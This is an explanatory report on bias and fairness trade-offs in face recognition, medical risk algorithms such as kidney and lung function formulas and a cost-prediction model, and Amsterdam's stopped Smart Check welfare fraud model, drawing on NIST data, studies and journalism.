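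False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. In mugshots, black people had the fewest false non-matches, but in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more than others. Whether face recognition works worse on black faces therefore depends on the type of error and the kind of photograph.

In its December 2025 guide to its latest results, NIST concludes that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. NIST highlights one search algorithm that falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women. With another, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women,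 so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. After adjusting for those numbers, the gap is still about 60-fold.

Age can widen the differences further. Grother (2026) reports in *Face Recognition* that a 2023 algorithm with a single threshold falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

### How developers narrow the gaps

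False non-matches often result from how a photograph is taken. Default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better, and under-exposure loses detail in darker faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also lists over-exposure of fair skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people as causes. Better lighting and exposure can therefore reduce errors without changing the algorithm. The mugshot results are consistent with this, because police use a photographic set-up designed to produce good images of people of all races. However, Grother and colleagues caution that differences in the time between photographs might also explain those results.

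Better photographs do much less to reduce false matches, whose rates differ between groups even when the portraits are excellent. NIST attributes these differences to developers not using diverse training images and not training their algorithms to equalise false match rates. In 2019, several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian people, sometimes lower than for white people. Their developers probably trained them on many East Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the training images. This indirect evidence supports balancing the data by adding images of underrepresented groups.

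To balance data by skin colour, developers need a way to measure it. Race is a poor guide, because skin colour varies widely within racial groups and racial categories differ between countries. The Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology, where doctors use it to assess skin cancer risk. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves only coarse divisions for everyone else.

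Google asked the sociologist Ellis Monk to help make its AI products more inclusive, The Star reported, and adopted his ten-shade skin tone scale. A finer scale can reveal a shortage of training images, or a cluster of errors, that a six-type scale would hide, though it does not correct the model. Monk is among the experts worried by recent political pressure on such work.

An organisation that buys a finished algorithm can raise the threshold until the group with the most false matches has an acceptable rate, as NIST advises, but this increases false non-matches for everyone. For search algorithms, some developers instead adjust each similarity score based on the other scores in the same search, so that a high score counts for less when many people in the gallery resemble the photograph.

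### Whether fairness reduced accuracy

The second Gender Shades audit is evidence against the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, and the overall error rate fell at all three companies. According to AI News, IBM's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 83.5% for darker-skinned women, from 88% to 99.4% for darker-skinned men and from 92.9% to 97.6% for lighter-skinned women, and stayed the same for lighter-skinned men. The companies may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use, since they could obtain the photographs and tune their products to them.

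Face recognition provides similar evidence. In 2019 a few search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches between demographic groups. One of them, from the Japanese company NEC, was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another developer, says its algorithm ranks first in most scenarios in NIST's latest results and in the top tier for fairness in false matches.

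The COMPAS trade-offs arise when a developer cannot predict any better and must choose between errors. The products in the first audit could have been much more accurate for darker-skinned women. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also exempts perfect prediction, which face recognition can approach but crime forecasts cannot. Raising a threshold still involves a trade-off, so what a developer gives up for fairness depends on whether it improves the algorithm or only changes how a system uses the scores.

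### Disputes over the tests

Gender Shades tested only sex classification, and Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited it as evidence against face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves called for research on whether the gaps persisted in other tasks. NIST then found large gaps in face recognition too, mainly in false matches.

The figures also went out of date quickly. The audit tested versions from April and May 2017, which all three companies had replaced by August 2018. Buyers do not always update as fast, and Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

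Industry groups object to the emphasis on ratios. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men. Both rates are low, which is a good answer to concerns about unlocking a phone but a weaker one for searches. Comparing a black woman with 1,000 other black women would produce one false match on average, compared with 0.1 for a white man searched against 1,000 other white men. The operator could prevent most of these errors by raising the match threshold, but the system would then miss more true matches.

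Privacy SOS, a privacy campaign, emphasises instead that most algorithms in the 2019 study performed worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. The two accounts are compatible because the algorithms differed so much. NIST advises buyers to know how their own algorithm performs.

Other critics, writing in Tech Policy Press, argue that NIST's photographs are of higher quality than those used in practice. NIST accepts that its images do not include every kind of defect, but replies that demographic gaps in false match rates appear even with good photographs. Poor images raise false non-match rates, but their effect on the gaps in false match rates depends on the algorithm.

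### Wrongful arrests and wider surveillance

Grother says a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed every time if the photographs are reasonably clear, genuine and not too far apart in time, and the person is in the gallery. Police looking for an unknown offender often cannot tell whether the offender is in the gallery.

Police have traditionally searched without a threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, ranked by similarity. If the offender is not in the gallery, all 50 are the wrong person, regardless of demographic group or the algorithm's accuracy, and an officer must reject every one. People find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or short of time, and a gallery of millions may well contain a close lookalike.

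Police arrested two black men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, after face searches pointed to the wrong man. Grother uses their cases to argue that evaluations should cover both the algorithm and the person who reviews its results. An algorithm that returns a lookalike may be working as designed. The wrongful arrest follows when police treat a resemblance as an identification without enough other evidence.

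A threshold offers little protection if the operator can lower it. In Grother's illustration of a search with software from Clearview AI, a threshold of 45 produces no candidates, so the operator tries 42 and gets two leads. Private companies can also act on false matches. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial surveillance for five years after its system produced thousands of false matches.

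Civil-liberties groups add that greater accuracy may make surveillance worse, because a system that recognises everyone equally well also tracks everyone better. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation that found US police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans. It also found that African Americans were more likely than people of other ethnicities to be stopped by police and to be subjected to face searches.

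Equal false match rates would not make this burden equal, because the number of false matches also depends on whom the police search for and whose photographs they hold. If police search for members of one group twice as often as members of another, and hold twice as many photographs of that group, its members will have about four times as many false matches, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups. More varied training images cannot remove that difference, but limits on searches and stored photographs could reduce it.

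## Medical algorithms: choosing the right target and removing race

Unlike a face recognition developer, a hospital looking for the patients who most need help has no record of the correct answer, so it must predict something else. One widely used American algorithm predicted the cost of care, and so underestimated how ill black patients were. In tests, predicting a different target removed most of this bias without using anyone's race. Formulas for kidney and lung function are a harder case because they included race on purpose, and removing it helps some patients and hurts others.

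### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used products. They had its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

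The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores.

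Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat black patients. Because of this gap, a black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same predicted cost.

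To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's race, along with their later health, which a hospital could not know in advance. It therefore shows how large the bias was, but a repaired algorithm would not necessarily select the same people.

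### Predicting health instead

For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data and in the same way, again without race. They changed only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. One label was avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
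|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group. Each model gives the same score to a black patient and a white patient with identical records, so the change needed no racial preference. More black patients qualify because more of them are seriously ill. Some patients of any race with high costs and fewer illnesses lose their places. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to steps meant to alter the racial balance, but a hospital could answer that the programme exists to manage illness.

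Whether the change reduces accuracy depends on what the hospital wants to predict. The patients selected by the model trained on illness account for less of the total spending, but more of the chronic disease, than those selected by the model trained on total cost. Even a hospital that cares mainly about money might prefer to predict avoidable costs, since care management works largely by preventing emergencies. The model trained on avoidable costs is the best of the three at finding them, and it selects more black patients than the total-cost model.

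Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results concern the algorithm's scores and do not show how much the new label would improve patients' health.

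Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias by choosing labels carefully, without special statistical methods. That is easier in medicine than in criminal justice. Hospitals can check a cost forecast against blood tests and diagnoses, although these also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that police never detect.

### What the race term did

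Doctors grade kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, and from the patient's age and sex. More creatinine in the blood suggests slower filtering. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in black people. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass and raised the estimate for black patients to compensate:

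estimated GFR for a black patient ≈ 1.16 × estimated GFR for another patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

The race multiplier raised black patients' estimated GFR by about 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). This mattered most near the limits for treatment. US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated GFR falls to about 20. Someone with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but the multiplier would raise the estimate for a black patient with the same blood test to about 21, and that patient would have to get sicker to qualify.

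In spirometry, a common lung test, a patient blows into a device that measures how much air comes out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value they expect in a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Until recently, they often matched for race too, using equations that gave lower expected values for black patients. Suppose a man breathes out 2.7 litres in one second. If doctors expect 3.5 litres, he reaches 77% of the expected value and falls below the usual normal range, which starts at 80%. If they expect 3.0 litres because he is black, he reaches 90% and appears healthy.

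In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a kidney formula that doesn't use race, according to the medical news site HCPLive. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based kidney formulas in July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

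The American Thoracic Society followed in April 2023, recommending race-neutral equations for lung tests. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) gives the main reasons. Low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever a patient's race, and race-specific equations predicted clinical events no better than neutral ones. They could also hide disease. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* lists childhood pollution and poor nutrition among the more likely causes of lower lung function. If those causes damaged the lungs of the black people in the reference group, a race-specific norm would include that damage in what counts as healthy.

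### Kidney patients who gain and lose

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that removing the multiplier and changing nothing else would classify 981,038 more black adults as having kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. The developers of the 2021 equation instead refitted the formula to patients of all races together. This lowered estimates of kidney function for black patients by less than removing the multiplier alone would, and raised them for everyone else.

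In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-black adults would lose their diagnosis if race were removed from the formula. Williams argues that the old formula was the fair one, because black and non-black patients with the same directly measured GFR received the same treatment recommendations. This is the argument for calibration from the COMPAS dispute. If creatinine relates to kidney function differently in the two groups, a formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex must be wrong on average for at least one of them. Some non-black patients would then get treatment too late, and some black patients would get a diagnosis they do not need.

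There is now evidence of a benefit for black patients waiting for a kidney. From January 2023, OPTN required transplant centres to credit black candidates for waiting time they had lost under the old formulas. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the records of 181,314 candidates, 31% of them black. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025. The average gain was 1.7 years, according to Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of black candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) puts the average wait at three to five years, so a 1.7-year credit is substantial.

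Donated kidneys are scarce, so credit given to one candidate can delay a transplant for another. If each additional transplant for a black candidate meant one fewer for a non-black candidate, non-black candidates would lose about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. HCPLive reports that the study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants among non-black candidates, although an effect this small might be hard to detect. OPTN (2024) had earlier found that deaths on the waiting list fell in every racial group and that black patients' chance of a transplant within a year of listing rose by 3.2 percentage points. OPTN compared outcomes before and after the policy, so it cannot separate the policy's effects from those of other changes in transplant care.

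*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) found that only 109 of 274 eligible patients at one centre got credit, and that 104 missed out because the centre lacked the old laboratory results it needed. Nationally, 32% of black candidates' listings were changed in the first year, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. OPTN updated its requirements for these reviews in September 2025. In February 2026 a federal judge allowed a black veteran to sue the United Network for Organ Sharing over the old formula, as Caulder (2026) reports in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*.

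The credits use race to correct the effects of a formula that also used race. Defenders can say that the credits restore waiting time that identifiable people lost because of the formula. Critics can reply that a white patient who lost years because of poverty or a late referral gets no credit. Federal policy has meanwhile moved against weighing race in transplants. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, quotes a rule due to take effect in July 2026 under which allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule revised requirements, which had included attention to racial equity, for hospitals in a federal transplant programme. It did not address the kidney formula or the credits.

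### Lung tests, jobs and disability pay

The effects of the lung equations reach beyond treatment, because employers and benefit agencies also use the results. Projections from national survey data show what would happen if everyone replaced the race-specific equations of 2012 with the neutral ones of 2022:

| Projected change | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
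| Lungs too weak for firefighting jobs | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Annual disability pay for veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

A black veteran with damaged lungs could gain thousands of dollars a year, while a black applicant to a fire department could be rejected because of the same test result. White veterans and applicants face the reverse. Far fewer people would notice a change than the firefighting figures include, because those figures cover all adults who work with dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire department.

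Removing race can also affect treatment. In one experiment, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for black patients. This might spare some patients dangerous complications but cause others to miss an operation that could cure them.

The race-based and race-neutral equations predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. The race-neutral equations find more real disease among black patients but also raise more false alarms, while among white patients they find less disease and raise fewer false alarms.

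Studies of people whose results change under the race-neutral equations give those equations more support. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* looked at black Americans whose lungs were normal by black standards but impaired by white ones. Their death rate was almost double that of black people who were normal by white standards, and they were 48% more likely to be breathless. The race-specific norm had therefore labelled many people at serious risk as healthy. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better at accounting for breathlessness or for lung damage on CT scans. In the 2025 study of lung function over time, patients' later decline was also consistent with the neutral classifications.

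*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) found that, at a hospital serving mainly poorer patients, the switch changed 34% of black patients' lung volume tests from normal to abnormal, compared with 5% of white patients' tests. A 2025 article by Khazanchi and three colleagues calls for a remedy for people whose disability or workers' compensation payments may have been too low, according to Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group that has dropped race from its lung tests. The kidney credits are a precedent, but back payments would require money and old test records.

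### When leaving race out makes predictions worse

Some predictions become less fair to black patients when a model ignores race. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) shows how this happens when one group has poorer medical records. Its example is bowel cancer, which is more likely in people whose relatives have had it. Doctors tend to know and record family history better for white patients.

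In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people. In each group, 200 people have an affected relative and a 6% risk of cancer, and the other 800 have a 2% risk. Doctors record the family history of 180 of the 200 in the first group but only 50 in the second. People without a recorded history then have an average risk of 2.1% in the first group and 2.6% in the second, where they include 150 people at 6% risk. A model that doesn't use group membership estimates a 2.4% risk for everyone without a recorded history, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

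Zink and colleagues tested this idea on 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a relative with bowel cancer (5.9% against 8.4%), although a slightly higher share of them developed the disease within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants and made no detectable difference among black participants.

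The researchers then compared a model that left out race with one that included it and let family history count differently for black and white people. The race-blind model predicted too little cancer for black participants and too much for white ones. Black people made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-adjusted one. If doctors used such a model to decide whom to screen, removing race would mean fewer screenings for black people, the group with more cancer.

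Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from a 0.606 to a 0.613 chance of ranking a person who developed cancer above one who did not. The race-adjusted model also has a drawback for individuals, because it gives almost no weight to a black patient's family history, even if that patient knows for certain that a parent had bowel cancer.

Obermeyer worked on both this study and the one about costs, and the findings are compatible. A race term can compensate for an input that is less reliable in one group, but it cannot repair a biased label. If black patients' cancers also went unrecorded, a race-adjusted model could learn to underestimate their risk. Zink and colleagues warn that in other settings race adjustment may fail to improve predictions or may worsen disparities. Khor and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, describe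 a similar division of opinion. Some argue that including race may make a social category look biological, and others that excluding it may reduce accuracy and harm minority patients most.

### Better measurements and current rules

Opponents of race terms reply that race is a crude stand-in for the factors that affect the prediction. *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race* (2025) notes that racial categories are poor proxies for genetic variation. A recent Nigerian immigrant and an American with one black grandparent may tick the same box, though their ancestry and childhood conditions have little in common. Even if a race term is right on average, it can be badly wrong for either of them.

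Measuring the underlying cause would avoid this problem. Laboratories can estimate kidney function from cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, which makes a race term less necessary. For patients close to a treatment threshold, doctors can measure filtration directly. In the cancer example, clinics could take a fuller family history from every patient. Until such data exist, developers have to choose between correcting crudely for race and accepting a known error. Zink and colleagues accept race adjustment for today's records and argue that medicine must also improve those records.

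*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools.

Federal law does not ban race terms outright, but it forbids discrimination through patient care decision support tools and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify any that use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs (Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). Organisations had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology said in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that changes at the health department had left its enforcement plans unclear. In June 2026 the department announced that a court had struck down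 the gender-identity parts of the wider regulation and that the regulation's core protections remained in force (HHS, 2026).

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it would cover the cost algorithm, which used age and sex. But reviewing those inputs would not reveal that the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing.

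## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed some families into poverty, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Also in 2019, Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and took unusual care to make it fair. According to *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* introduces the newsroom's joint investigation of the project with Trouw and MIT Technology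 Review, published in June 2025. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on applicants' data that privacy law did not let it share.

### The model and its inputs

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which carries the MIT Technology Review story. Smart Check, the city's model, would take over the first screening. The city hoped to run fewer investigations and find problems in a higher share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

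The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, income, housing situation, number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. An older scorecard used in Amsterdam and Leiden had included gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input:

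score = f(baseline + contribution of assets + contribution of addresses + …),

where f converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Staff can therefore see how much each input raised a person's score. A score above 0.56 marked an application as worth investigating, but the model could not reject anyone. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the official Dutch list of government algorithms, one employee had to confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

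The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. These records had the same weakness as the arrest data behind COMPAS, because they covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

### Approval from experts, objections from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, called on the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data in this way.

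The council also objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The developers removed year of birth and some other inputs in response, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, but they continued with the project. Members of the elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, shortly before the live pilot.

### Which kind of fairness the city chose

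Journalists and officials could measure the first version's bias in several ways. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results:

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
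| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

That measure has a drawback of its own. A group's false positive share equals

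(1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

and the figures in the table imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would satisfy the city's standard. Yet a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have a 37% chance of a flag, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant.

### Reweighting the old cases

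The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

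The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Suppose the old files cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 investigation-worthy Western applicants counts as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83, half the weighted Western cases are investigation-worthy. Swapping the two weights does the same for the non-Western group. An input that predicted investigation-worthy cases only because it was correlated with nationality then no longer helps the model predict them.

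On the test cases, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

The developers did not try to correct any other bias. Lighthouse Reports found that the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting by nationality widened this gap. The city later replied that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

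### The live pilot

In a pilot that ran from spring to summer 2023, Smart Check screened 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. The effort to reduce bias against migrants appeared to have overcorrected.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the applications the model flagged warranted investigation about as often as those caseworkers chose. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

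The pilot was too small to measure bias precisely. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Some of the apparent reversal may have been due to chance, although the city had no evidence that the model was fair.

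In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No selection method could meet that condition, since every test leaves some doubt. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council backed the decision in April 2024.

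### How a correction can overshoot

A model that is balanced on old cases can become unbalanced on new ones if the applicants differ. Suppose a model can use two warning signs, several recent addresses and unexplained savings, and nobody has both. Among people in the old files who did nothing wrong, the signs are distributed like this:

| For every 100 people in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
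| Several addresses | 10 | 20 |
| Unexplained savings | 10 | 5 |

The first version flags everyone with several addresses and ignores savings, so it wrongly flags twice as many non-Dutch people as Dutch people. Reweighting makes addresses count for less and savings for more. The second version flags half of the people with several addresses and everyone with unexplained savings, so it wrongly flags 15 people in each group.

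Now suppose that several addresses are equally common among new Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, at 10 in every 100. The old files may have contained more such migrants because caseworkers found them especially suspicious. If nothing else changes, the results are:

| Wrong flags per 100 people | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| First version, old files | 10 | 20 |
| Reweighted version, old files | 15 | 15 |
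| First version, new applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Reweighted version, new applicants | 15 | 10 |

One possible explanation is that the first version would have been balanced on the new applicants, and the correction created a bias against Dutch people. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal in bias harder to explain than the excess of flags, which probably came from a threshold that was too low.

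More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If the shares were exactly 50% among training cases and 7% among new applicants, and the two groups were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean a 56% chance of a real problem in a training case but only about a 9% chance for a new applicant. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer people, but the remaining flags would not necessarily have been fair.

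### What people concluded from the failure

The city can claim that its safeguards worked, since it tested for bias before and during the pilot, opened the system to journalists, and stopped after 1,582 applications. It roughly estimates that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, argues that fairer systems require trial and error and that someone has to bear the consequences of mistakes. The Participation Council had wanted to spare welfare applicants those consequences, but the city overruled it.

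Amsterdam followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI, and Lighthouse Reports judged the resulting system both biased and ineffective. This is limited evidence for the more pessimistic conclusion that developers can tune a model to look fair in tests but cannot make it stay fair in use, because the city tried one correction on one model and stopped before trying another. The correction, reweighting, changed how much each old case counted, but it kept a subjective label and gave the model no new information about which applicants had made mistakes. By contrast, the face recognition companies made their products better at identifying people, and the hospital researchers chose a better label.

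Evidence from other governments is sparse. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) uses five years of decisions to audit a working public employment system, and notes that researchers still know little about how such systems behave once agencies use them.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it should not have built the model. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Such biases are hard to detect because each subgroup contains few people. Dividing applicants in two by each of five characteristics creates 32 subgroups, and in the pilot each would have had an average of about 50 people, with about 13 flagged.

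De Zwart's deeper objection is to judging people by data on past behaviour, and equal error rates would not resolve it. Amnesty International also opposes using AI for such decisions in social services. Dutch courts have limited such profiling without banning it. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life.

Smart Check looked for errors in applications already submitted, so it did not have to forecast future conduct as COMPAS does. A city that checks applications also has to decide which ones to check. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on far more people. Random checks would spread the burden evenly and give the city records that did not depend on caseworkers' suspicions, but with fraud in 3% of applications, 408 random checks would find only about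 12 fraudulent ones.

The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit takes a middle position. According to the Pulitzer Center, it accepts profiling only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out the organisation's advice on selecting existing welfare recipients for re-examination. De Zwart suggests using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

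Amsterdam has not tried again. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use.

### The caseworkers' record

When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. It had tested those decisions during development for comparison, which agencies rarely do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot.

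Both findings depend on city staff's judgement of which flags were wrong. If staff clear Dutch applicants more readily than migrants with similar paperwork, more flags against Dutch applicants will count as errors. An apparent bias against Dutch applicants could then partly reflect staff's leniency towards them.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot was a decision to use a biased process. Chen asks, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" This may be because a single model applies the same error to every applicant, while caseworkers' errors vary. But the caseworkers' errors formed a pattern too, and Chen notes that nobody tried to correct it systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council, who opposed the model, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

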